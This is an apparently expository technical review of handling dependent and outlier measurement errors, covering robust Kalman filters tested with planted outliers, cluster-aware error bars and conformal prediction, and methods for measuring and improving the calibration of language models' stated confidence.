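Suppose a real change happens in one minute out of 1,000, an error of this kind affects one output in 100, and, for simplicity, these errors always give 25. After one odd output, an error is ten times as probable as a change. If errors are independent, the probability of two in a row is 1 in 10,000, so after two odd outputs a change is already ten times as probable as errors. After five, it is ten million times as probable. But if an error has a 0.9 probability of continuing into the next minute, the probability of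 five in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0066. An error is then still more than six times as probable as a change, and a change becomes the more probable explanation only after 23 odd outputs in a row.

The conclusion therefore rests on an assumption about how long errors last, and the outputs can't settle it. Write each output as

$$x_t = \theta_t + b_t + e_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the true length, $b_t$ is a persistent error and $e_t$ is fresh noise. Add any sequence of numbers to $\theta_t$ and subtract the same sequence from $b_t$, and every output stays the same. An outside reference breaks the tie. This could be a second instrument with separate errors, or an object of known length in the same photograph. If the system also gets the known object wrong, the jump is probably an error.

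Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, makes the same point about language models that grade other models' answers. Agreement among the graders can't reveal a bias they share, so detecting it requires cases whose correct grade is known independently of them.

### Modelling the error or spacing the outputs

One remedy is to put the persistent error into the state, so that a filter estimates $b_t$ alongside $\theta_t$. Suppose the length is constant, the fresh noise is negligible, and the error follows $b_t = \varphi b_{t-1} + \text{noise}$. Subtracting $\varphi$ times the previous output from each output leaves

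$$x_t - \varphi x_{t-1} = (1-\varphi)\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

These differences have independent noise, so the usual calculation applies. The first output counts in full and each later one counts as $(1-\varphi)/(1+\varphi)$ of an output. With $\varphi = 0.9$, 100 outputs count as 1 + 99/19, or 6.2, slightly more than the 5.8 from the plain average. As $\varphi$ approaches 1, the error becomes a constant bias and later outputs add no information. The method assumes that we know $\varphi$ and that the truth moves differently from the error. If both drift at similar speeds, the filter divides each movement between them according to the variances we gave it, and its estimate can be wrong even when its reported uncertainty is small.

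Spacing the outputs apart requires less modelling. If we keep every tenth output of the 100, the correlation between neighbours falls from 0.9 to 0.35, and the ten that remain are equivalent to 5.2 independent outputs. Little information is lost, but anyone who treats them as ten independent outputs is still overconfident. Keeping every twentieth leaves five outputs equivalent to 4.1 independent ones, which is close enough for many purposes. Valentin and colleagues used spacing when they kept runway measurements at least a second apart. Spacing works only for errors that fade, so it doesn't help if a model misunderstands a question in the same way every time.

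### Error bars for dependent outputs

Dependence also affects the studies that measure calibration. Zhao notes that 2,000 dependent responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones, so error bars that ignore the dependence are too narrow. Suppose a model answers ten questions in each of 200 conversations, is right 80% of the time and always reports 82% confidence. If all 2,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points, and the two-point gap would look significant. If answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the standard error is 1.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

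Cluster-aware standard errors make this correction from the data, without a separate estimate of $\rho$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give a formula that, for $N$ answers grouped into clusters $c$, amounts to

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clust}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{\substack{i,j\in c\\ i\neq j}} u_i u_j$$

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the deviation $u_i$ is the score of answer $i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the average score. A calibration study can replace the score with the gap between the reported confidence and the outcome. The double sum grows when deviations in the same conversation tend to have the same sign. The formula allows any dependence within a cluster but assumes that clusters are independent of each other. This assumption fails if, for example, many conversations draw on the same faulty document.

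Clustered confidence intervals are also reliable only with many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated data sets of 3 to 100 questions and found that the clustered intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely when data were scarce. If every answer is right, all the deviations are zero and the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters $d\theta$ and $d(1-\theta)$. In that model, two answers from the same cluster have a correlation of $1/(1+d)$, so fitting $d$ estimates the intraclass correlation.

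Block resampling suits long sequences without natural clusters. One draws blocks of consecutive outputs at random, with replacement, joins them into a new sequence of the original length and recomputes the result. The spread of the results over many repetitions gives the error bar. Each block preserves the dependence inside it, so blocks must be long enough for the correlation between errors to fade. At a lag-one correlation of 0.9, outputs 50 steps apart are almost independent. A thousand outputs then provide 20 blocks, but a hundred provide only two, which is far too few. The method also assumes that the sequence behaves the same way throughout. Zhao lists block resampling alongside cluster-aware methods and models with hidden states, and considers none of them suitable for every case.

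### Conformal prediction without exchangeability

Split conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, which dependent errors can still satisfy. If the calibration errors and the new error all share a common component, any ordering of them is equally probable and the coverage guarantee holds. The guarantee fails when the order matters, for example when Monday's calibration cases share one error and Tuesday's new case has another, or when errors drift so that recent cases resemble the new one more than older cases do.

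Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, remove the dependence before applying the conformal step. Their method is for a Markov process, in which the next value depends only on the last few. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the distribution of each value given the ones just before it.
2. Replace each value with its rank in that distribution, a number between 0 and 1.
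3. Apply conformal prediction to the ranks, which are independent if the estimated distributions are right.
4. Convert the result back into an interval for the next value.

If normal errors have a lag-one correlation of 0.9 and the last error was one standard deviation too high, the next error has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Its 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.05 to 1.75 standard deviations, whereas an interval that ignored the order would run from −1.96 to 1.96. The method thus accounts for the dependence and gives narrower intervals, provided that someone learns the true value after each prediction. Coverage is only approximate because the distributions are estimates. Dai and colleagues bound the error in overall coverage, assuming that the process behaves the same way over time and that its dependence fades quickly. They also describe a bootstrap that resamples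 the ranks one by one, which avoids choosing a block length.

Drift also violates those assumptions. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, studies completely arbitrary sequences. For these, a guarantee for each prediction is useless because the interval would have to cover nearly the whole range of possible values. Coverage on average over time is still possible if the true value becomes known after each prediction. Srinivas's algorithm uses one interval until it has missed too often. It then finds the shortest interval that would have met the coverage requirement on past data, widens it by a chosen factor above 3, and uses the widened interval from then on.

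This protection comes with extra misses. Suppose the values lie between 0 and 1, the shortest useful interval is 0.001 wide, and we accept intervals five times as wide as the best fixed one. The number of misses can then exceed the target by a factor on the order of ln 1000/ln 5, or about 4, and Srinivas proves that no algorithm can do substantially better. If the sequence is exchangeable, a different setting of the same algorithm needs no extra width and almost no extra misses. But no algorithm achieves the best result in both situations, so the user has to decide beforehand how much drift to expect.

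## Simulations of tracking filters with planted outliers

A tracking filter builds each estimate on the previous one, so one bad measurement can spoil several later estimates as well as the current one. To test how well filters resist this, researchers usually simulate a true path and noisy measurements of it, replace some of the measurements with outliers, and compare each filter's estimates with the true path.

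### The Kalman filter

Rudolf Kalman described the standard filter in 1960. It assumes that the true state $\theta_t$ (a length, say, or a position and a velocity) moves by a known rule plus some random change, and that each measurement $y_t$ depends on the state in a known way, plus noise:

$$\theta_t = F\theta_{t-1} + \text{noise with covariance } Q, \qquad y_t = H\theta_t + \text{noise with covariance } R$$

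The filter stores an estimate $m$ and its covariance $P$. The predict step moves the estimate forward in time and adds the uncertainty from the random change:

$$m^- = Fm, \qquad P^- = FPF^\top + Q$$

The update step then moves the prediction towards the measurement. The Kalman gain $K$ determines how far:

$$K = P^-H^\top\left(HP^-H^\top + R\right)^{-1}, \qquad m = m^- + K\,(y - Hm^-), \qquad P = (I-KH)\,P^-$$

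A confidence report enters the filter through $R$. If a vision network reports a standard deviation with each measurement, $R$ is the square of that standard deviation. For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, the gain is $P^-/(P^-+R)$, which weights the measurement and the prediction by their inverse variances.

Suppose a system measures a machine part every minute while the part slowly warms and lengthens. The filter predicts 10 cm with a variance of 0.1, and the reported standard deviation of 0.5 makes $R$ equal to 0.25, so the gain is 0.1/0.35, or 0.286. A good measurement of 10.3 moves the estimate to 10.09 and lowers its variance to 0.071. Random change in the length then adds 0.05 to the variance before the next measurement.

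The filter applies the same gain to a measurement of 25, which moves the estimate to 14.29. The variance again falls to 0.071, because $y$ does not appear in the formula for $P$. The filter therefore reports a standard deviation of 0.27 for an estimate that is off by 4.29, or about 16 standard deviations. Each later measurement of 10 removes only about a third of the remaining error, and after five of them the estimate is still half a centimetre too high.

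Misplaced confidence makes this worse, as it did in the weighted average earlier. If the system had reported a standard deviation of 0.05 for the 25, the estimate would have jumped to 24.63.

### The weighted observation likelihood filter

*Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) proposed the weighted observation likelihood filter, or WoLF. It raises each measurement's likelihood to a power, $W^2$, that depends on how far the measurement is from the prediction. For normal errors, this is the same as replacing $R$ with $R/W^2$. The rest of the Kalman update is unchanged, so the filter needs no iteration.

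One version lowers the weight gradually:

$$W^2 = \frac{1}{1+r^2/c^2}, \qquad r = \frac{|y-Hm^-|}{\sqrt{R}}$$

The constant $c$ sets how quickly the weight falls. When $c^2=\nu$, the weight is the Student's t weight from earlier, rescaled so that it never exceeds 1. Duran-Martin and colleagues note that in 1981 Mike West derived an equivalent update for one heavy-tailed error distribution, the Cauchy.

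With $c = 2$, the measurement of 25 gets a weight of 0.0044, which raises $R$ from 0.25 to 56.5. The estimate moves only to 10.03, and its variance stays close to the predicted 0.1, as it should when a measurement adds almost no information. The good measurement of 10.3 gets a weight of 0.92 and moves the estimate to 10.08, almost as far as in the ordinary filter.

The rejecting version gives a measurement full weight if $r^2$ is at most a chosen cut-off and no weight otherwise. One down-weighting version uses the plain distance $|y-Hm^-|$ without dividing by the reported standard deviation. This makes no real difference if every report is the same. If reports vary, this version discounts a 15 cm miss equally whether the system reported a standard deviation of 0.5 cm or 10 cm, so it loses some of the information in a good confidence report.

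All three versions compute the weight without using the prediction's uncertainty. Suppose that after a long gap without measurements, the predicted length has a standard deviation of 3 cm. A measurement 3 cm away is then ordinary, but $r$ is 6, so the first version cuts its weight to 0.1 and the rejecting version would probably discard it.

### Why one measurement has bounded influence

Duran-Martin and colleagues measure influence by replacing the latest measurement with a contaminated one and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posteriors with and without the contamination. In the ordinary Kalman filter, contamination changes the estimate but not its covariance. For a single quantity, the divergence is $K^2\Delta^2/(2P)$, where $K$ is the Kalman gain, $\Delta$ is the size of the contamination and $P$ is the posterior variance, so it grows without limit as $\Delta$ increases.

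In the weighted filter, the divergence has a part from the change in covariance and a part from the shift in the estimate. The first part is bounded because the weight lies between 0 and 1: the covariance can't be larger than the predicted one or smaller than the one that full weight would give. The second is bounded if $W^2$ times the size of the measurement stays finite, which holds for all three versions. In the part-length example, a measurement at distance $d$ from the prediction shifts the estimate by

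$$\frac{P^-d}{P^-+R+d^2/c^2}$$

This peaks at 0.17 cm, for a measurement about 1.2 cm away. Anything further off moves the estimate less.

The rejecting version gives no weight to measurements beyond its cut-off but full weight to those just inside it. When Duran-Martin and colleagues contaminated the last of 20 simulated measurements, the maximum influence of that measurement was higher in the rejecting version than in the down-weighting version.

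The theorem covers only contamination of the latest measurement. It treats the prediction as fixed, even though the prediction depends on all earlier measurements and the weight depends on the prediction.

### Experiments with WoLF

In the main tracking experiment, an object moved in a plane at a nearly constant velocity while a sensor measured its position. Duran-Martin and colleagues ran 500 trials of 1,000 steps with each of two kinds of bad measurement. In one, the errors followed a t distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom, whose variance is about 200 times what the filters assumed. In the other, each measurement had a 5% chance of being centred on twice the true position, an error that a software bug could cause.

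The simulations compared WoLF with two older robust filters. The Bernoulli filter infers whether each measurement is an outlier, and the inverse-Wishart filter re-estimates the noise covariance at every step. Both repeat their calculation several times per measurement. Running times are relative to the ordinary Kalman filter.

| Filter | Accuracy with t errors | Time | Accuracy with doubled positions | Time |
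|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-Wishart | Similar to Kalman | 1.2 | Not robust | 5.3 |
| Bernoulli | Similar to Kalman | 2.0 | Tracked correctly | 3.7 |
| WoLF, down-weighting | Better than the older filters | 1.0 | Tracked correctly | 1.0 |
| WoLF, rejecting | Better than the older filters | 1.0 | Tracked correctly, with some large errors | 1.0 |

The large errors in the last row came from false alarms. The rejecting version discarded about 7% of the good measurements, and each time the filter had to rely on its prediction alone. A particle filter, which tracks many random guesses at once, was about as accurate as WoLF but much slower.

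Two other experiments used filters for nonlinear problems. In the first, the state was the weights of a small neural network, which a filter learned from nine public data sets one example at a time. Duran-Martin and colleagues replaced 10% of the target values with random numbers between −50 and 50. On the data set they report in most detail, the ordinary filter had three times the error of down-weighting WoLF. The Bernoulli and inverse-Wishart filters were as accurate as WoLF but took 12 and 6 times as long, respectively. Gradient descent, the usual way to train such a network, was 40% faster than WoLF but had twice the error. The robust filters kept their advantage as the share of bad values rose to 45%, even though their settings had been chosen for 10%.

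The second simulation used a simplified model of the atmosphere with 100 variables, in which each reading had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being recorded as 100. The rival method clipped large errors at a threshold, much like the Huber loss. With the best threshold, it did about as well as a version of WoLF that rejects outliers, but it was more sensitive to a poor choice of threshold. A clipped outlier still shifts the estimate by as much as the threshold allows, so a threshold that is too high lets outliers distort the estimate more.

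Planting the outliers shows how much error they cause. The researcher can run the same path with and without them, change how often they occur, and measure every error against the true position. Real tracking data rarely allow any of this. But the researcher also decides what a bad measurement looks like. Doubling a position, for example, produces a huge error far from the origin and almost none close to it, and nobody knows how often real sensors fail this way.

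Duran-Martin and colleagues also used the known truth to tune the filters. They chose each filter's settings by minimising its error on the first trial, measured in the tracking experiment as distance from the true path. Someone with a real sensor would have to set $c$ without that information. The researchers also list a known $R$ among the assumptions they would like to remove. WoLF therefore doesn't replace recalibration. If the reported variances are too small for ordinary errors, the version that divides by them will discount good measurements.

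### Student's t filters

The basic t filter does not limit an outlier's pull, at least at the moment the outlier arrives, even though the t likelihood limits an outlier's pull on an average.

Roth, Ardeshiri and colleagues (2017) explain in *Robust Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing Using Student's t Distribution* that the exact posterior has no compact formula if the prediction and the measurement error each have their own t distribution. In their numerical example, the posterior had two peaks after one outlier and a lopsided shape after another. To get a usable filter, they assume that the prediction error and the measurement error follow a joint t distribution, which gives both the same unknown scale factor.

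The estimate then moves exactly as in the Kalman filter. For one measured quantity, only the squared scale changes, by the factor

$$\frac{\nu+\delta^2}{\nu+1}, \qquad \delta^2=\frac{(y-Hm^-)^2}{P^-+R}$$

This is the same effect that made the multivariate t regression in the previous section give ordinary least-squares estimates.

With $\nu = 3$ and the reported variances used as squared scales, the measurement of 25 moves the t filter's estimate to 14.29, as before. But the factor is about 161, so the reported scale rises from 0.27 to 3.4, which is reasonable for an estimate that is 4.29 too high. The larger scale raises the next gain to 0.98. If the next measurement is 10, the estimate drops back to 10.09, while the ordinary Kalman filter's estimate would still be 12.89. The t filter's estimate therefore moves with the outlier but recovers quickly, whereas WoLF's estimate barely moves.

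### Variational filters

Variational filters keep separate scale factors and approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution. They typically alternate between estimating the state with the current noise scale and updating the noise scale from the remaining error.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Robust Kalman Filters*, build such a filter from a t-based loss. In units of the reported standard deviation, an error $e$ raises the variance from $\tau^2$ to $\tau^2+e^2/\nu$. This matches WoLF's formula when $\tau = 1$ and $\nu = c^2$. However, WoLF measures the error once, from the prediction, while this filter measures it from the updated estimate and repeats the update until the estimate converges. Li, Shi and colleagues prove that it converges if the degrees of freedom are high enough.

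Their filter can discount the prediction in the same way, which helps when the object makes a sudden move. As before, the choice of degrees of freedom determines whether the filter discounts the prediction or the measurement when they conflict. The filter can also learn a lasting change in the noise level, and it uses a probabilistic rule to choose between learning such a change and treating a large error as a one-off.

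Straka and Hanebeck (2026), in *Fixed-structure Gaussian Mixture Filtering with Robust Measurement Updates under Outliers*, put a variational t update inside a filter that represents the posterior as a mixture of normal distributions. They simulated a radar that measures the distance and direction of a moving object. The direction errors had a standard deviation of about 0.8 degrees for 90% of measurements and 5 degrees for the rest. Over 1,000 runs, their filter's typical error in one coordinate was 6.3 metres, compared with 8.4 for an unscented Kalman filter (a standard version for nonlinear problems) and 6.9 for a particle filter with 100,000 samples. In a second test with noisier direction measurements, the errors were 8.5, 9.5 and 10.5 metres respectively.

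The robust filter was still overconfident. Its ANEES, which should be close to 1, was 1.9 in the first test and 2.1 in the second. The other filters scored between 2.3 and 3.6. An ANEES of 1.9 means the reported standard deviations would have to be about 38% larger to match the errors. Straka and Hanebeck had even matched the variance in the filters' noise model to that of the planted noise, an advantage users of a real sensor would seldom have.

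### The price of robustness

Roth and colleagues argue that the t filter performs no worse on average than the Kalman filter when the noise is normal. If a step starts from the correct estimate and covariance, the factor above has an expected value of exactly 1, so the update matches the Kalman update on average.

In *Multi-sensor Suboptimal Fusion Student's t Filter*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested the same basic filter over many steps and found that it does have a drawback. They simulated one moving target and two sensors whose errors had standard deviations of 20 and 10 metres. With probability $p$, a sensor's standard deviation rose tenfold for one step. The random changes in the target's motion also grew tenfold with the same probability. They tried values of $p$ from 0 to 0.2, with 1,000 runs of 100 steps for each, and compared Kalman and t filters under several ways of combining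 the sensors.

Without outliers, the Kalman filters were more accurate under each of these methods, probably because the factor equals 1 only on average. Its variation from step to step makes some later gains too high and others too low.

The result reversed with few outliers, and most t filters gave better positions than their Kalman counterparts once $p$ reached 0.02. The exception was covariance intersection, a cautious method for sensors whose errors may be correlated, where the t version did better only when $p$ was above 0.04. When $p$ was above 0.03, the best filter for position was a t filter that averaged the two sensors' posteriors with optimised weights. The same filter was the best for velocity only once $p$ reached 0.08.

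On these figures, a user who expects fewer than about one bad measurement in fifty may do better with the ordinary filter. I wouldn't apply that threshold elsewhere, since it depends on outliers being ten times as large as normal errors. The simulation also planted sudden target movements along with the bad measurements. Any surprising measurement raises a t filter's next gain, which helps it catch up with a real movement, so part of its advantage may come from tracking these movements rather than from handling bad measurements.

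How the sensors are combined also affects how much accuracy is lost. Stacking both measurements into one is optimal for a Kalman filter when there are no outliers. But if each sensor fails independently 5% of the time, the stacked measurement contains an outlier 9.75% of the time. When one sensor fails, a t filter with one shared scale factor discounts the good sensor's reading as much as the bad one's.

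### When bad measurements come in runs

Duran-Martin, Li, Straka and their colleagues all drew the outliers independently at each step. At a 5% rate, two outliers in a row occur about once in 400 steps, and five in a row about once in 3.2 million. The WoLF tracking experiment with doubled positions had 500,000 steps, so it probably contained no run of five. One supplementary WoLF experiment presented its inputs in sorted order, which made successive cases similar, but the planted errors were still independent.

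Independent outliers are easier to handle because the measurement before each one is usually good. The prediction is then close to the truth, so a measurement's distance from it is a reasonable sign of error. The table shows what happens to the part-length estimate when this does not hold. Every filter starts with a prediction of 10 and a variance of 0.1, and every measurement is exactly 10 or 25.

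| Filter | After one 25 | After a 25, then a 10 | After two 25s | After five 25s | Number of 25s until within 1 cm of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | 14.3 | 12.9 | 17.8 | 23.0 | 7 |
| WoLF, down-weighting, $c=2$ | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 43 |
| WoLF, rejecting | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Never |
| Student's t, $\nu=3$ | 14.3 | 10.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 2 |

If the 25s are errors, the t filter does worse than the ordinary Kalman filter after two of them. The first raises the t filter's reported uncertainty so much that its estimate moves almost all the way to the second. If somebody has swapped the part and 25 is correct, the t filter is the best of the four. Down-weighting WoLF then takes 43 minutes to catch up, and the rejecting version never does, because its cut-off depends only on $R$ and it keeps discarding correct measurements however uncertain its prediction becomes.

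The right response depends on how long errors last, as in the earlier example of a swapped part, and none of these four filters estimates that. A simulation with independent outliers and a smoothly moving object also gives no reason to avoid a very slow filter, because the object never makes a jump the filter could miss.

Smaller lasting errors get past all four filters. With the steady bias of 0.6 cm from earlier, $r$ starts small and shrinks further as the estimate drifts upward. Eventually the prediction contains the whole error, and the biased measurements get full weight.

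*Robust Filtering* (Chughtai, 2024) distinguishes biases, which may come from a miscalibrated sensor or a clock error, from sporadic outliers, and develops a separate filter to detect and correct the biases. Some of its simulations plant biases of varying duration, and others compare constant with momentary biases.

Straka and Hanebeck's radar also had a lasting bias in the measured direction. Each second, the bias kept about 99% of its value and changed by a random amount. All the filters included this bias in the state and were given the model of how it changed. The robust update reduced the error in position, but in the first test the typical error in the estimated bias was 0.794 radians for both the robust filter and the unscented Kalman filter.

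## Controlled tests of the confidence language models state

Questions with known answers let researchers check a language model's stated confidence, much as a simulated path lets them check a tracking filter.

### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki et al., 2025) tested how well models put intervals around their own estimates. Its benchmark, FermiEval, uses 1,000 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer key gives only the nearest power of ten, which is $10^{13}$ for the pennies. The model has to name two whole numbers, $L$ and $U$, such that the answer lies between $10^L$ and $10^U$ with a given confidence.

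Each interval gets a Winkler score, which is a proper scoring rule for intervals. If $d$ is the distance by which the interval misses the answer, or zero if it contains the answer, the score at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

$$(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

Lower scores are better. At 99% confidence, each power of ten by which the interval misses the answer adds 200 points, so an interval from 10 to 12 scores 2 if the answer is 11 and 202 if it is 13. An interval from 8 to 14 scores 6 in both cases.

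The main test covered GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference to how often the intervals contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained 63% of the answers when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. For a normal distribution, a 99% interval is 57% wider than a 90% one.

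The misses were also large. The three models' average score at 99% was 293. At 200 points per power of ten, that is an average miss of about 1.4 powers of ten across all questions, or roughly four across only the questions missed.

Epstein and colleagues then applied a conformal adjustment, which moved both ends of every interval outward by an amount fitted on half of the questions. On the other half, coverage rose to about 99% and the average score fell by 59%, to 119. At 90% confidence, the score fell by 25%. A score of 119 is still poor. Since only about 1% of the answers fell outside the new intervals, either the intervals spanned dozens of powers of ten or the remaining misses were that large.

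GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than its written intervals. The researchers asked it for a single whole number and built intervals from the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens. These intervals contained 85%, 89% and 90% of the answers at the three confidence levels. Part of the overconfidence therefore seems to arise when the model turns its uncertainty into two written limits.

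### Why the tails go missing

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model infers a full distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it for each query, which they call a perception tunnel. The slice contains a share $\beta$ of the probability, its position varies at random between queries, and the model treats it as the whole distribution. An interval that covers $1-\alpha$ of the slice therefore covers only $(1-\alpha)\beta$ of the full distribution. With $\beta = 0.66$, actual coverage is 59% when 90% is requested and 65% when 99% is requested, and it can never exceed 66%.

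Written reasoning may add to the effect. A model that writes out one chain of reasoning bases its answer on that chain. On average, this makes it more certain than it would be if it averaged over all the chains it could have written.

If the hypothesis is right, one can correct the intervals without knowing $\beta$ by asking the same question many times, then taking a low quantile of the lower limits and a high quantile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that these quantiles converge on the limits of the full distribution. A 99% interval requires the lowest half-percent of the lower limits, which takes several hundred queries per question.

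However, the remedy recovers only the model's own distribution, which may be wrong. A simpler possible explanation for flat coverage is that, on about a third of the questions, the model makes a mistake, such as using the wrong formula or unit, that puts its estimate far from the answer. A slightly wider interval would still miss the answer, and misses of four orders of magnitude fit this explanation well. Repeated queries could help decide between the explanations, because the limits would scatter if the slice moved but stay in the same wrong place if the mistake were consistent.

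### Choosing a likelihood for such estimates

Suppose a model gives $10^8$ to $10^{12}$ as its 99% interval. If errors are normally distributed, taking the interval at face value implies a standard deviation of 0.78 powers of ten around $10^{10}$. But an interval with 65% coverage extends close to one standard deviation on each side, so the standard deviation should be about 2.1. Coverage was about the same whatever percentage the prompt requested, so it is safer to ignore the percentage and calibrate the width of the intervals against past answers.

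A normal curve with a larger standard deviation still has tails that are too thin. For this interval, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2.1 has 65% of its probability inside the limits, but its average miss is 1.2 powers of ten outside them, compared with roughly four in FermiEval. Student's t with two degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.65 also has 65% of its probability inside, but its average miss is 3.1 powers of ten. A true answer of $10^{30}$ is about $10^{19}$ times less probable than one of $10^{10}$ under the normal curve, but only about 640 times less probable under the t distribution.

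A calibrated 99% interval from this t distribution extends 16 powers of ten on each side, eight times as far as the stated one. These numbers are only a starting point for other models. FermiEval tested small models and told them to keep each response under 256 tokens, so a user of a stronger model would have to refit the scale and degrees of freedom.

### How the wording changes the result

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) compares two ways of getting a model's confidence, using more than 900 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions meant to challenge leading models. In one, the model judges whether its answer is correct, and its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". In the other, the model lists several guesses with a probability for each. Switching from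 the yes-or-no judgment to the list lowered GPT-4.1's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.547 to 0.338 but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.409 to 0.535.

Kim and Kang got a similar result when they changed only the text before a fixed answer. In 8 of their 20 pairings of models and question sets, the change reversed which looked better calibrated, stated confidence or token confidence. Most of the effect came from the instruction in the prompt. Even two prompts that didn't mention confidence led to opposite conclusions in 4 pairings.

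Kim and Kang also supplied answers themselves and let the model write only the probability. In these small open models, the form of a correct answer affected stated confidence about twice as much as whether the answer was correct. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with several accepted forms of each answer, replacing one correct form with the standard one raised confidence by 11 percentage points. Across all the question sets, replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised confidence by 6 points, and in 22% of pairs the wrong answer got the higher confidence.

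In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) propose three measures of such effects. Robustness is high if confidence in a fixed answer stays the same when one rewords the prompt. Stability is high if answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. Sensitivity is high if confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes. The team tested five ways of estimating confidence on nine models and found that methods with good calibration or ranking often failed on robustness or sensitivity.

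Their simulation of 100,000 imaginary questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, shows how this can happen. One estimator uses the actual difficulty of each question but ignores the answer. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, even though it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. Reports like these help people decide which questions to check, but not which run to trust when two runs give different answers to the same question.

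### Fewer confident errors, or less confidence everywhere

A model can become better calibrated just by lowering all the confidence levels it reports, but its AUROC rises only if those reports get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The table gives calibration and AUROC for three methods. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retrains the model. DINCO (Wang and Stengel-Eskin) compares each answer with alternatives. PCHI, from *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), alters the model's internal activations.

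| Method | Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | Llama 3.1 8B, five question sets | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| ConfTuner | Qwen2.5 7B, five question sets | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| ConfTuner | Ministral 8B, five question sets | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |
| DINCO | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.786 |
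| DINCO | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.762 |
| PCHI | Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 0.219 | 0.117 | 0.665 | 0.903 |
| PCHI | Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 0.263 | 0.169 | 0.768 | 0.817 |

All three methods improved both ranking and calibration, so they did more than lower every confidence report. The models and questions differ too much for a comparison between the methods.

### Training with a tokenised Brier loss

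ConfTuner has the model write an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100. At that point the model has a probability $q_i$ for each possible number $i$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training lowers the loss

$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its confidence at random from the probabilities it gives to each number. The expected penalty grows with the squared distance between the reported and the true probability, so it is smallest when the model puts all its weight on the number closest to its true chance of being right. A model that is right two-thirds of the time on some kind of question therefore does best by always reporting 67. The training data only have to record whether each answer was right, not what the correct confidence would have been.

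Li, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require several steps of reasoning. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. On new HotpotQA questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041. The effect was weaker on unfamiliar material such as TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. There, ECE fell from 0.377 to 0.196 and AUROC rose only from 0.543 to 0.574. Qwen's average ECE was still 0.287 after training, so most of its miscalibration remained.

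The training also helped when the prompt asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a number. Llama's average AUROC rose from 0.572 to 0.651.

A small model can also learn to judge a larger one that users can't retrain. When a trained Llama model rated GPT-4o's answers, average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own reports. AUROC rose only from 0.595 to 0.628, so much of the improvement in ECE probably came from lower confidence overall.

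In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) adjust the words that express confidence instead of a numerical score. Their method estimates how confident a response sounds to readers and corrects that estimate with Platt scaling. It then looks up hedges, such as "probably", that roughly match the corrected estimate, and a language model rewrites the response with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used for fitting, but Platt scaling can't identify which confident answers are wrong.

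### Comparing an answer with its alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin trace much of the overconfidence to suggestibility. A model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim is in the prompt. In their example, a model states 60% confidence that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, also states 60% confidence that the year was 1990.

The two claims can't both be true, so DINCO divides the confidence in the answer by the total confidence in the answer and its alternatives. Here that gives 0.6/1.2, or 50%. If a third year also got 60%, the result would be 33%. DINCO treats any total below 1 as 1, so the division never raises the stated confidence. The model generates the alternatives itself, and DINCO uses a small language model to give less weight to any that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. The final score is the average of this result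 and the share of repeated runs that agree with the answer.

The division lowers confidence most when the model also rates the alternatives as plausible, which happened more often on questions it got wrong. For GPT-4.1, the division alone raised AUROC from 0.644 to 0.729, and including the repeated runs raised it to 0.786.

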